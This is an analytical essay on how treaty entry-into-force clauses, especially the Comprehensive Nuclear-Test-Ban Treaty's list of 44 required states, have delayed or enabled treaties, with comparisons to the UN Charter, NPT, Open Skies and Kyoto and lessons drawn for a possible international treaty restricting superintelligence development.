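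*Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history by a campaigner who reported on the talks from Geneva, shows that the argument over the list of 44 states was about eight of them. Five were the nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. The other three, India, Israel and Pakistan, had stayed outside that treaty and either had nuclear weapons or could build them.

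Negotiators paid little attention to entry into force for the first two years. Many had recently finished the Chemical Weapons Convention, where the clause was settled easily at the end, and they expected the same to happen here. Some early proposals required only a set number of ratifications. Japan suggested 30, while Australia and Indonesia suggested 60. A Swedish draft from 1993 asked for 40, including the five recognised nuclear powers, and the United States also treated those five as the minimum. Britain, France and Russia, joined later by China, wanted to require ratification by India, Israel and Pakistan too. France later became more flexible.

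The British ambassador, Sir Michael Weston, argued that a count of ratifications gave "no guarantee of adherence" by the countries that mattered for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Other governments had more specific reasons. China did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor. Russia saw the treaty mainly as a way to legally limit India, Pakistan and Israel, and may have doubted that China would join without India. Pakistan wanted India bound by the treaty, and Egypt and several other Middle Eastern states wanted Israel bound.

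The simplest such clause would have covered only the eight, and Britain suggested a formula for this in March 1996. It would have applied to the states on an IAEA list that had no legal obligation not to make nuclear weapons. The formula had little support. Japan and South Africa feared that it would legitimise three more nuclear powers, and some of the recognised powers did not want to share their special status. Israel, which has never said whether it has nuclear weapons, was willing to be listed among more than 40 states but not among only eight.

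The long list therefore served partly to disguise the short list of eight states, but it also gave vetoes to states outside the eight. Egypt, Iran and North Korea, three of the nine states whose ratifications are now missing, were not among the eight. Colombia ratified only in 2008 and Indonesia only in 2012, so either alone could have delayed the treaty's entry into force by more than a decade. Drafters of an AI treaty might add unnecessary vetoes in the same way if they used a neutral criterion, such as possession of large data centres, to avoid naming the United States and China.

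### The alternatives that failed

Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, tried another neutral criterion before settling on reactors. His draft of 28 May 1996 required ratification by the 37 states that would host the main seismic stations or the radionuclide laboratories of the treaty's monitoring network. Ramaker later said that he had meant this as a placeholder to get delegations bargaining. But Russia declared itself satisfied and regarded the clause as final, and China and Pakistan quickly endorsed it. On 26 June India withdrew its stations from the network, so the clause had damaged the monitoring system as well as relations with India.

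The United States, Australia, Iran and Austria each proposed ways to keep a list but let the treaty enter into force before the last few states on it had ratified. Ramaker put forward his own version on 20 June. China, Russia, Pakistan and the United Kingdom rejected it outright. India, Israel, Japan and the United States showed interest, but Ramaker's deadline for the talks was only days away.

Political leaders intervened even later. During the G7 summit in Lyon at the end of June, British officials telephoned Weston and told him to be more flexible, apparently after President Clinton had spoken to Prime Minister John Major. The call made no difference by then. Ramaker tabled the text with the 44-state clause on 28 June, and in early July Washington decided to support it because reopening the negotiations might have lost the whole treaty.

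It is uncertain whether the treaty could have been concluded without such a strict clause. Johnson concludes that China, Russia and the United Kingdom would all have accepted a slightly less rigid one. China's ambassador called binding the three outsiders very important, but he never called it a make-or-break issue, as he did with inspections. A former US official recalled a Russian memo proposing that, if the conference failed, the five recognised powers should conclude a treaty among themselves and then open it to others, as three of them had done with the partial test ban of 1963.

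This evidence is suggestive but thin. The memo rests on one official's recollection, and Johnson had campaigned for a test ban herself. Russia's ratification in 2000, after India and Pakistan had tested weapons and declined to sign, does not settle the question either, because Article XIV let Russia ratify without being bound before India was. If the insisting governments would otherwise have abandoned the treaty, one that was signed but not in force may have been the best result available.

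### India's objection

India had called for an end to nuclear testing since 1954, but by 1996 it objected to the treaty on two grounds. One was that a test ban without disarmament would freeze nuclear programmes at different levels and leave the five recognised powers ahead. According to the Acronym Institute, which reported on the talks, India opened the 1996 session with three working papers that linked entry into force and the preamble to a timetable for disarmament. It wanted the treaty to take effect only after all parties had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years. Other delegations doubted that India was serious, since the nuclear powers were certain to refuse.

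The second objection was to Article XIV itself. On 20 June India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the conference that her government would not accept any language affecting its sovereign right to decide whether to join. In July she said that if any countries insisted on listing India, "then those countries did not want the Treaty to enter into force".

India's legal complaint was weak because Article XIV does not oblige it to ratify. Ramaker stated on the record that every state remained free to decide, and that the conferences planned in case of delay had nothing to do with Security Council sanctions. But India's political complaint had merit, because the governments that insisted on naming it did so to press it to join. Weston, who represented one of those governments, reportedly said at an evening meeting on 26 June that India was "wriggling on the end of a hook". Ghose replied that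 India was no longer a colony and would not be bullied.

George Perkovich, an American expert on South Asia's nuclear politics, had warned earlier that month that requiring India's ratification would turn the treaty into a heated political issue there. He thought the best realistic outcome was a text that left Indian leaders room to sign later. India's politics were turbulent after an election in May, and its newspapers followed the negotiations daily. Being on the list also meant that India could keep the treaty from entering into force for everyone by refusing to ratify, instead of just staying outside it.

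India had announced that it would not join the test-ban treaty, and other governments listed it anyway. In a negotiation over superintelligence, by contrast, the United States and China would probably each demand that the other be listed, so neither could complain, as India could, that outsiders had imposed the condition. Either country could still block the treaty by refusing to ratify it.

The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so India was able to block the treaty's text in August. India then joined Iran in refusing to let the conference send the General Assembly even a procedural report that left the text out. On 22 August Belgium's ambassador got around this by asking, in the middle of a speech thanking his colleagues, for the draft to become an official conference document. The president recorded the decision before anyone objected. A few hours later Australia asked the UN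 Secretary-General to convene the General Assembly, where India had no veto.

Australia's resolution attracted 127 co-sponsors. On 10 September 1996 the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions. Bhutan, India and Libya voted against. Ghose told the Assembly, "India will never sign this unequal Treaty, not now, nor later." The Assembly had adopted the text over India's objection, but the treaty still could not enter into force unless India ratified it.

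### The nine missing states

The treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and 71 states signed that day, including all five recognised nuclear powers. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought the number of ratifying states to 179. Only 35 of these states are on the list of 44, and no listed state has ratified since Indonesia in February 2012.

According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified the treaty as of the end of August 2026. India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed it, and Russia had revoked its ratification in 2023.

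Clinton was the first leader to sign, but the US Senate did not vote until 13 October 1999. Forty-eight senators voted for the treaty, 51 voted against it, and one voted "present". With all 100 senators there, approval required 67 votes, so the treaty fell 19 short. Opponents argued that other countries could cheat and that the United States might be unable to maintain its arsenal without testing. Johnson attributes the defeat more to hostility between Clinton and the Republican majority than to the treaty's merits, and also thinks the administration did too little to make its case. President George W. Bush opposed the treaty. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification, but the Senate has not voted again.

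Several of the other holdouts seem to be waiting for a rival to ratify. Pakistan has said it will join when India does. Egypt appears to be waiting for Israel and perhaps Iran, and Johnson doubts that either Egypt or Iran will ratify unless Israel joins too. Chinese diplomats have explained the delay by saying that the National People's Congress is still considering the necessary legislation. Johnson's impression in 2009 was that China was waiting for the United States, and perhaps even India.

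The treaty's record counts against the theory that a named-state condition encourages states to ratify by making it safe. China has not ratified, although it could have done so at any time since 1996 without being bound before the United States. Pakistan had even better protection, because nothing in the treaty could take effect until India ratified. British officials had expected the strict clause to reassure Pakistan, whose signature would then leave India isolated and eager to join. Pakistan voted for the treaty in the General Assembly but never signed it.

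Pakistan's protection was not quite complete, because a nuclear test would surely breach a signatory's interim duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. If Pakistan had signed in 1996, it would have had to renounce its signature before answering India's tests with its own in May 1998. China had already signed, so this risk does not explain its delay in ratifying. More likely, ratifying first offered China too little, which is the weakness Gerber and colleagues identified in all-or-nothing rules.

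Other governments have also put little pressure on the holdouts when doing so would have meant giving something up. The United States negotiated a major nuclear trade agreement with India in 2007 and 2008 without mentioning the test ban. Oxford Research Group's *Reviewing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty at 20* points out that supporters of the treaty, such as Australia, could have used such deals to require some progress from India. The United States was in a weak position to ask for this because it had not ratified the treaty itself.

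The number of missing states can also rise. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000, some months after the US Senate rejected it, but withdrew its ratification in November 2023. According to the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports the treaty, Russia did so to "mirror" the position of the United States. President Putin had made the same comparison in October.

Russia could revoke its ratification by passing a domestic law because the treaty was not in force. If it had been, Russia would have had to give six months' notice and invoke its supreme interests. A named-state condition therefore makes it easy for an early ratifier to back out before the treaty takes effect, and a longer wait gives more governments the opportunity. An AI treaty could lose ratifications in the same way if one power ratified under a government that supported it and its rival took ten years to follow.

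### What exists without entry into force

The signatories set up the treaty's institutions without waiting for the last ratifications. They created a Preparatory Commission in Vienna, which runs a worldwide monitoring network. The full design has 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and about 90 percent of it is working. The stations detect shock waves in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and the air, and radioactive material released by explosions. When North Korea first tested a weapon in 2006, the network was only 60 percent complete, but 20 stations detected the explosion. The network has detected all five North Korean tests since then.

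Nuclear testing has also become rare. According to AP, Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, said in April 2026 that states had conducted more than 2,000 tests before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen since. North Korea conducted six of these later tests, and India and Pakistan conducted the rest in 1998. Some counts are higher because India and Pakistan set off several devices at once. No signatory has openly tested a nuclear weapon since signing.

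The treaty may be only part of the reason that testing stopped. All five recognised nuclear powers had stopped by the end of July 1996, two months before they signed. China and France completed their last series of tests during the talks. The United States and some of the others also secured generous funding for computer simulation and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Their weapons laboratories could therefore continue much of their work, so these governments gave up fairly little by not testing.

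States would give up far more by halting frontier AI development than by halting nuclear tests, so an AI treaty awaiting ratification could not count on the same voluntary restraint. A preparatory body would still be useful, since it could train inspectors and begin a register of AI chips before the treaty took effect. But it would probably detect less from a distance than the test-ban organisation does, because seismic stations can pick up an underground explosion from another continent and a training run produces no comparable signal. Inspectors would therefore depend more on access to data centres.

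Inspectors' lack of access is also the test ban's most obvious gap. Once the treaty is in force, a party will be able to request an inspection of a suspected test site, and inspectors will go there if at least 30 of the 51 members of an Executive Council agree. That council does not exist yet. Inspectors rehearsed at a former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan in 2008, but no state has a duty to admit them for a real inspection. During the negotiations the United States opposed Austria's proposal to apply the treaty provisionally, partly on the grounds that without full legal force an inspection would need the suspected state's cooperation.

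Inspections matter most when a suspected explosion is very small, because the treaty bans explosions of any yield, including some too small for the monitoring stations to detect. A review for President Clinton by General John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that the monitoring system could detect explosions equivalent to 10 tons of TNT or less at Russia's Arctic test site, and below 500 tons worldwide. The Hiroshima bomb was equivalent to about 15,000 tons.

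The U.S. State Department has publicly expressed concerns of this kind about Russian and Chinese activities since 2019, although both governments say they observe a moratorium. In late 2025 President Trump accused both countries of conducting tests and said he had instructed the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, replied that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first.

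The Korea Times reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was still warning at a General Assembly meeting on 31 August 2026 that any resumption of nuclear testing could lead to reciprocal tests and an arms race. Floyd's count remained below 12. An inspection might help to settle an accusation like Trump's, but the United States cannot request one because the treaty is not in force and still needs ratification from the United States, Russia and China, among others.

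The legal barrier to a new test is also weaker than it would be if the treaty were in force. The Arms Control Association says that Russia, as a signatory, must still not act against the treaty's object and purpose. The same duty applies to the United States and China, but any of the three could end it by renouncing the treaty. States that have ratified could argue that their own interim duty has lapsed because a thirty-year wait for entry into force is an undue delay.

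### Whether a count threshold would have done better

Critics often blame Annex 2 for the treaty's failure to enter into force. Carlson (2019) calls the formula "exceptionally difficult", and Johnson considers it unworkable. Part of this claim is easy to test because ratification dates are public. The table applies some alternative formulas to those dates, assuming that each state would still have ratified when it did.

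| Condition | Origin | When states would have met it | Nuclear-armed states that had ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 30 states | Japan | 19 March 1999 | France, United Kingdom |
| Any 40 states | Sweden's number without its named states | 15 July 1999 | France, United Kingdom |
| Any 60 states | Australia and Indonesia | 12 July 2000 | France, Russia, United Kingdom |
| Any 65 states | India, in August 1996 | 20 September 2000 | France, Russia, United Kingdom |
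| 40 states, including the five recognised nuclear powers | Sweden | Not yet | – |
| All eight nuclear-capable states | United Kingdom | Not yet | – |
| All 44 listed states | Adopted text | Not yet | – |

With the treaty's 180-day waiting period, a threshold of 40 ratifications would have brought it into force on 11 January 2000, and a threshold of 65 on 19 March 2001. If Russia had held back because the clause no longer guaranteed India's participation, the second date would have slipped by only 15 days, because Laos would have provided the 65th ratification on 5 October 2000. Annex 2 therefore kept the treaty out of force. A simple count of ratifications would have produced a working Executive Council and a right to inspect the parties' territory more than 25 years ago.

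It is less clear that this would have stopped any tests. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, when only 13 states had ratified, so none of these thresholds would have been met in time. North Korea first tested in 2006, and a treaty it had not joined could not have bound it. A threshold of 40 would have bound two nuclear-armed states, France and the United Kingdom, and neither has tested since. The clearest gain would have been with Russia, which would have had to withdraw formally in 2023 and might have faced inspections before then.

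Johnson expects a more indirect benefit. In an article on the lessons of the talks, she argues that a treaty in force draws in reluctant states through its rules and institutions, and that persuasion works better than legal coercion. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly supports her view. It needed ratification by any 65 states to take effect, and the Clinton administration helped win over the Senate in 1997 by warning that the United States would lose influence and important posts if the convention took effect without it.

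If the test ban had required only 40 ratifications, the same argument could have been made when the Senate considered it. The 40th state had ratified in July 1999, so senators voting in October would have known that the treaty would take effect in January whether or not the United States ratified. This might have changed a few votes, but the treaty needed 19 more. The main objections concerned verification and the reliability of American weapons, and a different entry clause would have addressed neither. Some senators might have liked a ban that bound other countries but not the United States.

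The other holdouts also had reasons beyond Article XIV. India wanted to keep its nuclear option and tested weapons less than two years after the General Assembly vote. Pakistan's position followed India's. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 without waiting for India, Israel or Pakistan, and none of them has joined in the more than 50 years since. China and France did join in 1992, which suggests that early entry into force can help bring in some reluctant states, though it may take 20 years.

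The clause still probably did the most harm in India's case. On 8 August 1996, India proposed a simple threshold of 65 and appeared to drop its demand that entry into force depend on a disarmament timetable. It did not offer to sign in return, and given the tests that followed, it would almost certainly have stayed out for some years even without the clause. But it would have had less reason to withdraw its monitoring stations, block the text in Geneva and swear never to sign. A later Indian government might then have found it easier to join.

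The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would still not be in force if Article XIV had named only the United States and China, the pair that matters most for an AI treaty. That list would have left out seven of the nine present holdouts, but the other two are the United States and China themselves. Both signed on the day the treaty opened for signature, both had already stopped testing, and each could have ratified without being bound before the other.

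## Treaties that required named states and did take effect

Several treaties with named-state conditions have taken effect, one of them only 66 days after signing. Each treaty's list of required states included the United States and either the Soviet Union or, later, Russia. The table compares four of these treaties with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

| Treaty | Ratifications required | Some states left off the list | First signed | In force | Time taken |
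|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations Charter | China, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States, and a majority of the other signatories | Brazil, Canada, India | 26 June 1945 | 24 October 1945 | 120 days |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States | China, France | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | 66 days |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States, and any 40 other signatories | China, France, India, Israel, Japan, West Germany | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 20 months |
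| Open Skies Treaty | 20 states, including 11 that the clause made indispensable | Norway, Poland, Spain | 24 March 1992 | 1 January 2002 | 9 years 9 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All 44 states in Annex 2 | Czech Republic, Iraq, New Zealand | 24 September 1996 | Not yet | 30 years so far |

### Treaties that took effect within two years

Article 110 of the United Nations Charter required ratification by five named states (the future permanent members of the Security Council) and a majority of the other signatories before the Charter could take effect. The United States deposited its ratification first, on 8 August 1945. The Soviet Union was the last of the five to do so, eleven weeks later, and three other states completed the majority the same day.

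The League of Nations had begun under a looser rule. Its founding text was part of the Treaty of Versailles, which needed ratification by Germany and any three of the five principal Allied powers. The treaty took effect in January 1920, although the US Senate had rejected it the previous November, and the United States never joined the League. If the treaty had required American ratification, the Allies might have accepted the Senate's reservations, or the League might never have started.

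The Partial Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows them underground. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished it in Moscow in less than two weeks. Under Article III, the treaty takes effect once all three states, which it calls the "Original Parties", have deposited their ratifications (*Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, 1963, Centre for International Law edition). The US Senate consented on 24 September and President Kennedy ratified the treaty on 7 October, according to NTI's copy. All three governments deposited their ratifications on 10 October.

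France had tested nuclear weapons since 1960, and China was a year away from its first test. The treaty could take effect without either state's ratification, and neither joined. France continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty could take effect only after the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and forty other signatories had ratified it. Article IX, which East Germany's law gazette, the *Gesetzblatt der DDR* (1969), printed in English, required ratification by the treaty's depositaries. The IAEA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1970), a circular announcing the treaty's entry into force, lists the three governments as depositaries. Article IX also defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. France and China met that definition, but the treaty did not name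 them as states that had to ratify. It also did not name West Germany and Japan, two of the countries that its drafters most wanted to keep from building weapons, which ratified in 1975 and 1976 respectively.

Britain ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1968. The US Senate postponed its vote after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, and consented only in March 1969. The United States and the Soviet Union then deposited their ratifications on the same day, 5 March 1970, as they had for the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. Under Article IX, neither would be bound until the other ratified, so they had no legal need to act together. The joint deposit may have been mostly ceremonial, but it also spared each government the embarrassment of waiting in public for the other.

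### The long wait for Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty lets its parties fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's entire territory. Each party must accept a yearly quota of flights, based roughly on its size. Under Article XVII, the treaty would take effect 60 days after 20 states had deposited ratifications. The 20 had to include the two depositaries, Canada and Hungary, and every state with a quota of eight or more flights.

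*Article XIII*, a Federation of American Scientists analysis of the treaty's closing articles, explains that the negotiators wanted to guarantee that the largest states would take part. The quota rule covered the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Turkey, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, along with Russia and Belarus, which shared a quota. Hungary was also required, which brought the total to eleven. Norway's quota of seven was just too low for it to be included.

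Eight of the eleven required states had ratified by the end of November 1994, according to the depositary's record, the Government of Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies, Helsinki, 24 March 1992*. The total number of ratifications reached 20 on 28 June 1995. If any 20 ratifications had been enough, the treaty would have entered into force on 27 August that year. Because it also needed Ukraine, Russia and Belarus to ratify, it took effect more than six years later.

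The arms control scholar Pál Dunay, in *The Treaty on Open Skies in Force*, traces the delay mainly to domestic politics. Ukraine's parliament failed three times to approve the treaty before doing so in March 2000. Some of these votes were badly organised, and deputies worried about the cost of preparing airfields. President Yeltsin sent the treaty to the Russian parliament in September 1994, but he and the lower house, the Duma, were deadlocked for years. Russian officers also remembered the American U-2 spy flights of the 1950s. The Duma approved the treaty by 281 votes to 103 in April 2001, after Yeltsin had left office, as the Arms Control Association reported in *Russian Duma Approves Open Skies Treaty*.

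Belarus had said it would ratify once Russia did. Some experts doubted that Belarus had to ratify at all, but Dunay thinks it did, because neither Belarus nor Russia had a quota of its own. The two countries deposited their ratifications together on 2 November 2001. Kyrgyzstan had signed but not ratified, but the Arms Control Association's *Open Skies Treaty to Enter Into Force* confirms that its ratification was not required.

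The six-year delay mattered less than its length suggests. The treaty's first distribution of flights gave the United States eight over Russia and Belarus and one, shared with Canada, over Ukraine. All of Germany's flights were over the same three countries. If the treaty had taken effect in 1995 without those countries, neither the United States nor Germany could have used any of these flights. During the delay, the signatories carried out more than 400 trial flights, and Russia took part in some of them.

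The United States ratified the Open Skies Treaty in December 1993, almost eight years before Russia, and did not have to open its airspace in the meantime. This is only weak evidence that a named-state condition makes it safe to ratify first, because ratifying Open Skies first would have been fairly safe even without the condition. A state that stays outside the treaty gains no right to fly over its members. If one state stops training powerful AI, by contrast, its rivals benefit whether or not they have joined the treaty.

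### Whether a short list is enough

Among these five treaties, those with fewer named states generally took effect sooner, partly because each additional named state lowers the chance that all of them will ratify. If each named state has a 95 percent chance of ratifying within ten years, independently of the others, a treaty that names three states has an 86 percent chance of taking effect in that time. The chance falls to 57 percent with eleven named states and to about 10 percent with 44.

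A longer list of required states also makes delay more comfortable for each of them, because a single holdout attracts all the attention. Dunay points out that Ukraine was in a favourable position while Russia and Belarus had not ratified either, because nobody could blame it alone for holding up the treaty.

The number of named states affects a treaty's timing less than one might think from these figures, since shortening the list speeds up a treaty only if it removes the states that are slowest to ratify. If the Open Skies clause had named only the United States and Russia, the treaty would still have taken effect on 1 January 2002, because Russia was among the last to deposit its ratification.

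The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Partial Test Ban Treaty required ratification by the same three named states, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty took about nine times as long to enter into force. The United States and the Soviet Union deposited their ratifications only on the day it took effect, so its additional requirement that forty other signatories ratify did not cause the delay.

### Whether the named states wanted the treaty

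The named states had mostly written the treaties that took effect quickly. The three Original Parties negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty among themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly presented the draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the General Assembly in May 1968, according to *The Nonproliferation Treaty* (2009), though they accepted several amendments from states without nuclear weapons. American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials drew up the main proposals for the UN Charter at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington in 1944.

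France did not take part at Dumbarton Oaks, but it was the second of the five named states to ratify the UN Charter. A state can therefore ratify quickly without having written the first draft. Helping to write a treaty also does not guarantee ratification. Russia took part in the final Open Skies negotiations and signed the treaty, and the United States did the same with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In both countries the president supported the treaty but the legislature did not. White House support for an AI treaty would therefore be poor evidence that the United States could ratify it.

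It is harder to test whether a state wanted a treaty, because the usual evidence is that it ratified. The treaty's terms for the named states are a better guide. The UN Charter gave each of them a permanent seat on the Security Council and a veto over its most important decisions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the three depositaries keep their nuclear weapons while it barred most other states from acquiring any. The Partial Test Ban Treaty restricted the named states more, but they could move their tests underground and did so.

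A treaty against superintelligence would put its heaviest burden on the states whose ratification it needed most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did almost the reverse, placing its strictest limits on countries that were not named in its entry-into-force condition. Under a superintelligence treaty, American and Chinese companies would have to stop their most valuable work. They would have no permitted alternative, like the underground testing that the Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed, unless the treaty left room for a good deal of research on weaker systems.

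Open Skies is a closer comparison, because its obligations fell heavily on Russia. Russia and Belarus together had to accept up to 42 flights a year, as many as the United States and more than three times as many as any other party. The Russian Foreign Ministry later called opening the country to these flights a very difficult decision and cited the nine-year delay as proof. It was arguing that the treaty did not favour Russia, so it had reason to stress the difficulty.

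A 2001 analysis for the Duma was more favourable. It concluded that Russia would learn more about the United States and NATO at little expense, since Russian satellites could not match the detail of aerial photographs. It also predicted that Russia could lease its observation planes to other countries. Similar benefits might help an AI treaty through the Senate or the Standing Committee. One would be inspections of the rival's data centres, and another might be a guaranteed supply of chips for permitted uses.

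### Leaving objectors off the list

In the four treaties that took effect, no one used the list of required states to pressure a state that had refused to join. France and China opposed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, so the negotiating states went ahead without them, and did so again with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Western governments did urge Russia for years to ratify the Open Skies Treaty, but Russia had already signed it.

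India's record shows the difference most clearly. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not require India's ratification, and India signed it within days and began depositing its ratification on the day the treaty took effect. In 1996 other governments put India on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's list of required states against its will, and it refused to sign. That treaty still cannot take effect until nine listed states ratify it, and all of them except China and North Korea are parties to the partial ban.

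This comparison may exaggerate the effect of the list. The partial ban left India free to test underground, which it did in 1974 and 1998, while the comprehensive ban would have prohibited underground tests too. Some of the seven might have refused a complete ban under any entry clause.

The five cases cannot show whether the length of the 1996 test-ban treaty's list or the pressure on India did more harm, because that treaty had both. But it could have failed to take effect without that pressure, since the United States and China accepted their places on the list and still have not ratified the treaty.

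The cases also cannot show how a short list would work with reluctant states. In the three treaties that took effect quickly, the named governments were few and willing. Negotiators may have kept the lists short because they already knew who would ratify. If so, the short lists resulted from agreement among the great powers and did little to produce it.

The 1963 test ban could also work without the states that objected to it. French and Chinese tests added to the radioactive fallout, but the other powers' restraint still reduced it. A ban on superintelligence could not simply leave out the United States or China if either objected.

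### Two lists for an AI treaty

A list naming only the United States and China would be shorter than any of the five lists. If each state had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, the treaty would have a 90 percent chance of taking effect in the simple model. But that figure assumes that both governments would be willing to ratify, which they would still have to show.

The American record is mixed. The United States ratified the UN Charter in six weeks and the Partial Test Ban Treaty in about two months. It took 20 months each to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, and it has never ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. China's record is even less encouraging. Of the five treaties, only the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty lists the People's Republic as a required state, and the People's Republic has not ratified it. The China named in the UN Charter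 was the Republic of China, whose government later moved to Taiwan.

A longer list might add South Korea, which makes much of the world's supply of memory chips used for AI, and the Netherlands, home of the company that builds the most advanced chip-printing machines. It might also include Japan, which supplies other equipment and materials, and countries with large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates. Drafters would probably want Taiwan most of all, but it could not deposit a ratification with the United Nations.

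A good reason to include chip-producing states is that a producer outside the treaty could supply somebody trying to build superintelligence, even though it might never try to build it itself. France posed a similar problem while it was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1970s it agreed to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium, and cancelled the sale only after American pressure.

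Supplier states can cooperate without being on the list of states that must ratify. France joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates limits on nuclear exports, in the mid-1970s but did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could likewise agree to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment before they ratified an AI treaty.

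Requiring every named state to ratify makes a treaty less likely to take effect. Suppose a treaty named the United States, China and eight other states, and each had an independent 95 percent chance of ratifying. The chance that all ten ratified would be 60 percent. If the treaty required the two powers and any six of the other eight, the chance would be about 90 percent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty used this kind of clause, requiring three named states and a minimum number of others, and it seems a better model than Annex 2 of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

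Either list would protect the two powers only until the treaty took effect. The United States left Open Skies in November 2020, and Russia followed in December 2021. The treaty stayed in force for the others, but they could no longer fly over American or Russian territory, as Graef notes in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because it has fewer parties than it needed to take effect. If China left an AI treaty that still had other members, the United States would remain bound until its own withdrawal took effect, unless a separate clause released it.

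## Thresholds based on a share of emissions, trade or shipping

Several agreements on the environment, trade and shipping have used share thresholds, and most of them also required a minimum number of states.

### When one state can block

At a threshold of T percent, a state can block a treaty alone if it holds more than 100 − T percent of the total. The figure 100 − T is also the treaty's margin, the largest total share that can stay outside while the threshold can still be met. Each refusal reduces the margin, so if states holding r percent have already refused, another state can block the treaty if it holds more than 100 − T − r percent. A state that has no veto when governments adopt the treaty can therefore gain one when other states refuse to ratify.

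The table applies the rule to six agreements.

| Agreement | Minimum number of states | Minimum share | Share needed to block alone | Time from adoption to taking effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 11 | Two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986 | More than 33.3% | 15 months |
| Information Technology Agreement (1996) | None | About 90% of world trade in the products covered | More than about 10% | 6½ months, to the first tariff cuts |
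| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 | 55% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | More than 45% | 7 years 2 months |
| Ballast Water Management Convention (2004) | 30 | 35% of world merchant shipping tonnage | More than 65% | 13½ years |
| Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling (2009) | 15 | 40% of world merchant shipping tonnage, plus a condition on recycling capacity | More than 60% | 16 years |
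| Paris Agreement (2015) | 55 | 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | More than 45% | 11 months |

The two agreements with the lowest percentages took the longest to enter into force, probably because negotiators ask for a high percentage when they already know that the states with the largest shares are willing to ratify. A low percentage surely does not cause delay in itself.

### How Russia acquired a veto over Kyoto

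The Kyoto Protocol set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. Article 25, reproduced in the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, required at least 55 parties to the UN climate convention to ratify. These had to include industrialised countries that together produced at least 55 percent of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The protocol would take effect on the ninetieth day after both conditions were met.

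The Kyoto conference attached an official table of emissions shares, compiled by the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC). The United States had 36.1 percent, Russia 17.4, Japan 8.5 and Germany 7.4. No country had more than 45 percent, so none could block the protocol alone when governments adopted it.

President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001, which reduced the share of emissions that could stay outside the Kyoto Protocol without blocking it from 45 percent to 8.9. Russia's share was almost twice that, and UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* called its ratification "vital". Japan's share was slightly too small to block the protocol on its own. But Australia, with 2.1 percent, also stayed out until December 2007, which reduced the margin to 6.8 percent and made ratification by both Japan and Germany necessary too. Both had ratified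 by 4 June 2002.

By the treaty collection's dates, Iceland became the 55th party on 23 May 2002. Only three of the 55 were industrialised countries in the official table (Iceland, Romania and the Czech Republic), and they accounted for 2.5 percent of the emissions. Within two weeks, the European Union's fifteen members, Japan and a few others raised the total to about 36 percent. Canada and Poland helped bring it to 44 percent by the end of the year.

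The total then barely moved for almost two years. Switzerland added 0.3 percentage points in 2003, while the other parties waited for Russia to ratify. Russia deposited its ratification on 18 November 2004, which took the total to about 62 percent, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005.

### What Russia gained by waiting

Russia's first gain came at a climate conference in Marrakesh in November 2001. Under the protocol, countries could count carbon absorbed by their managed forests towards their targets, up to a cap. In Bonn that July, governments had agreed on a Russian allowance of at least 17 million tonnes a year, according to edie's *Russia stalls final outcome of international climate talks*. In Marrakesh, Russia threatened to block the protocol's detailed rules unless it got a larger allowance.

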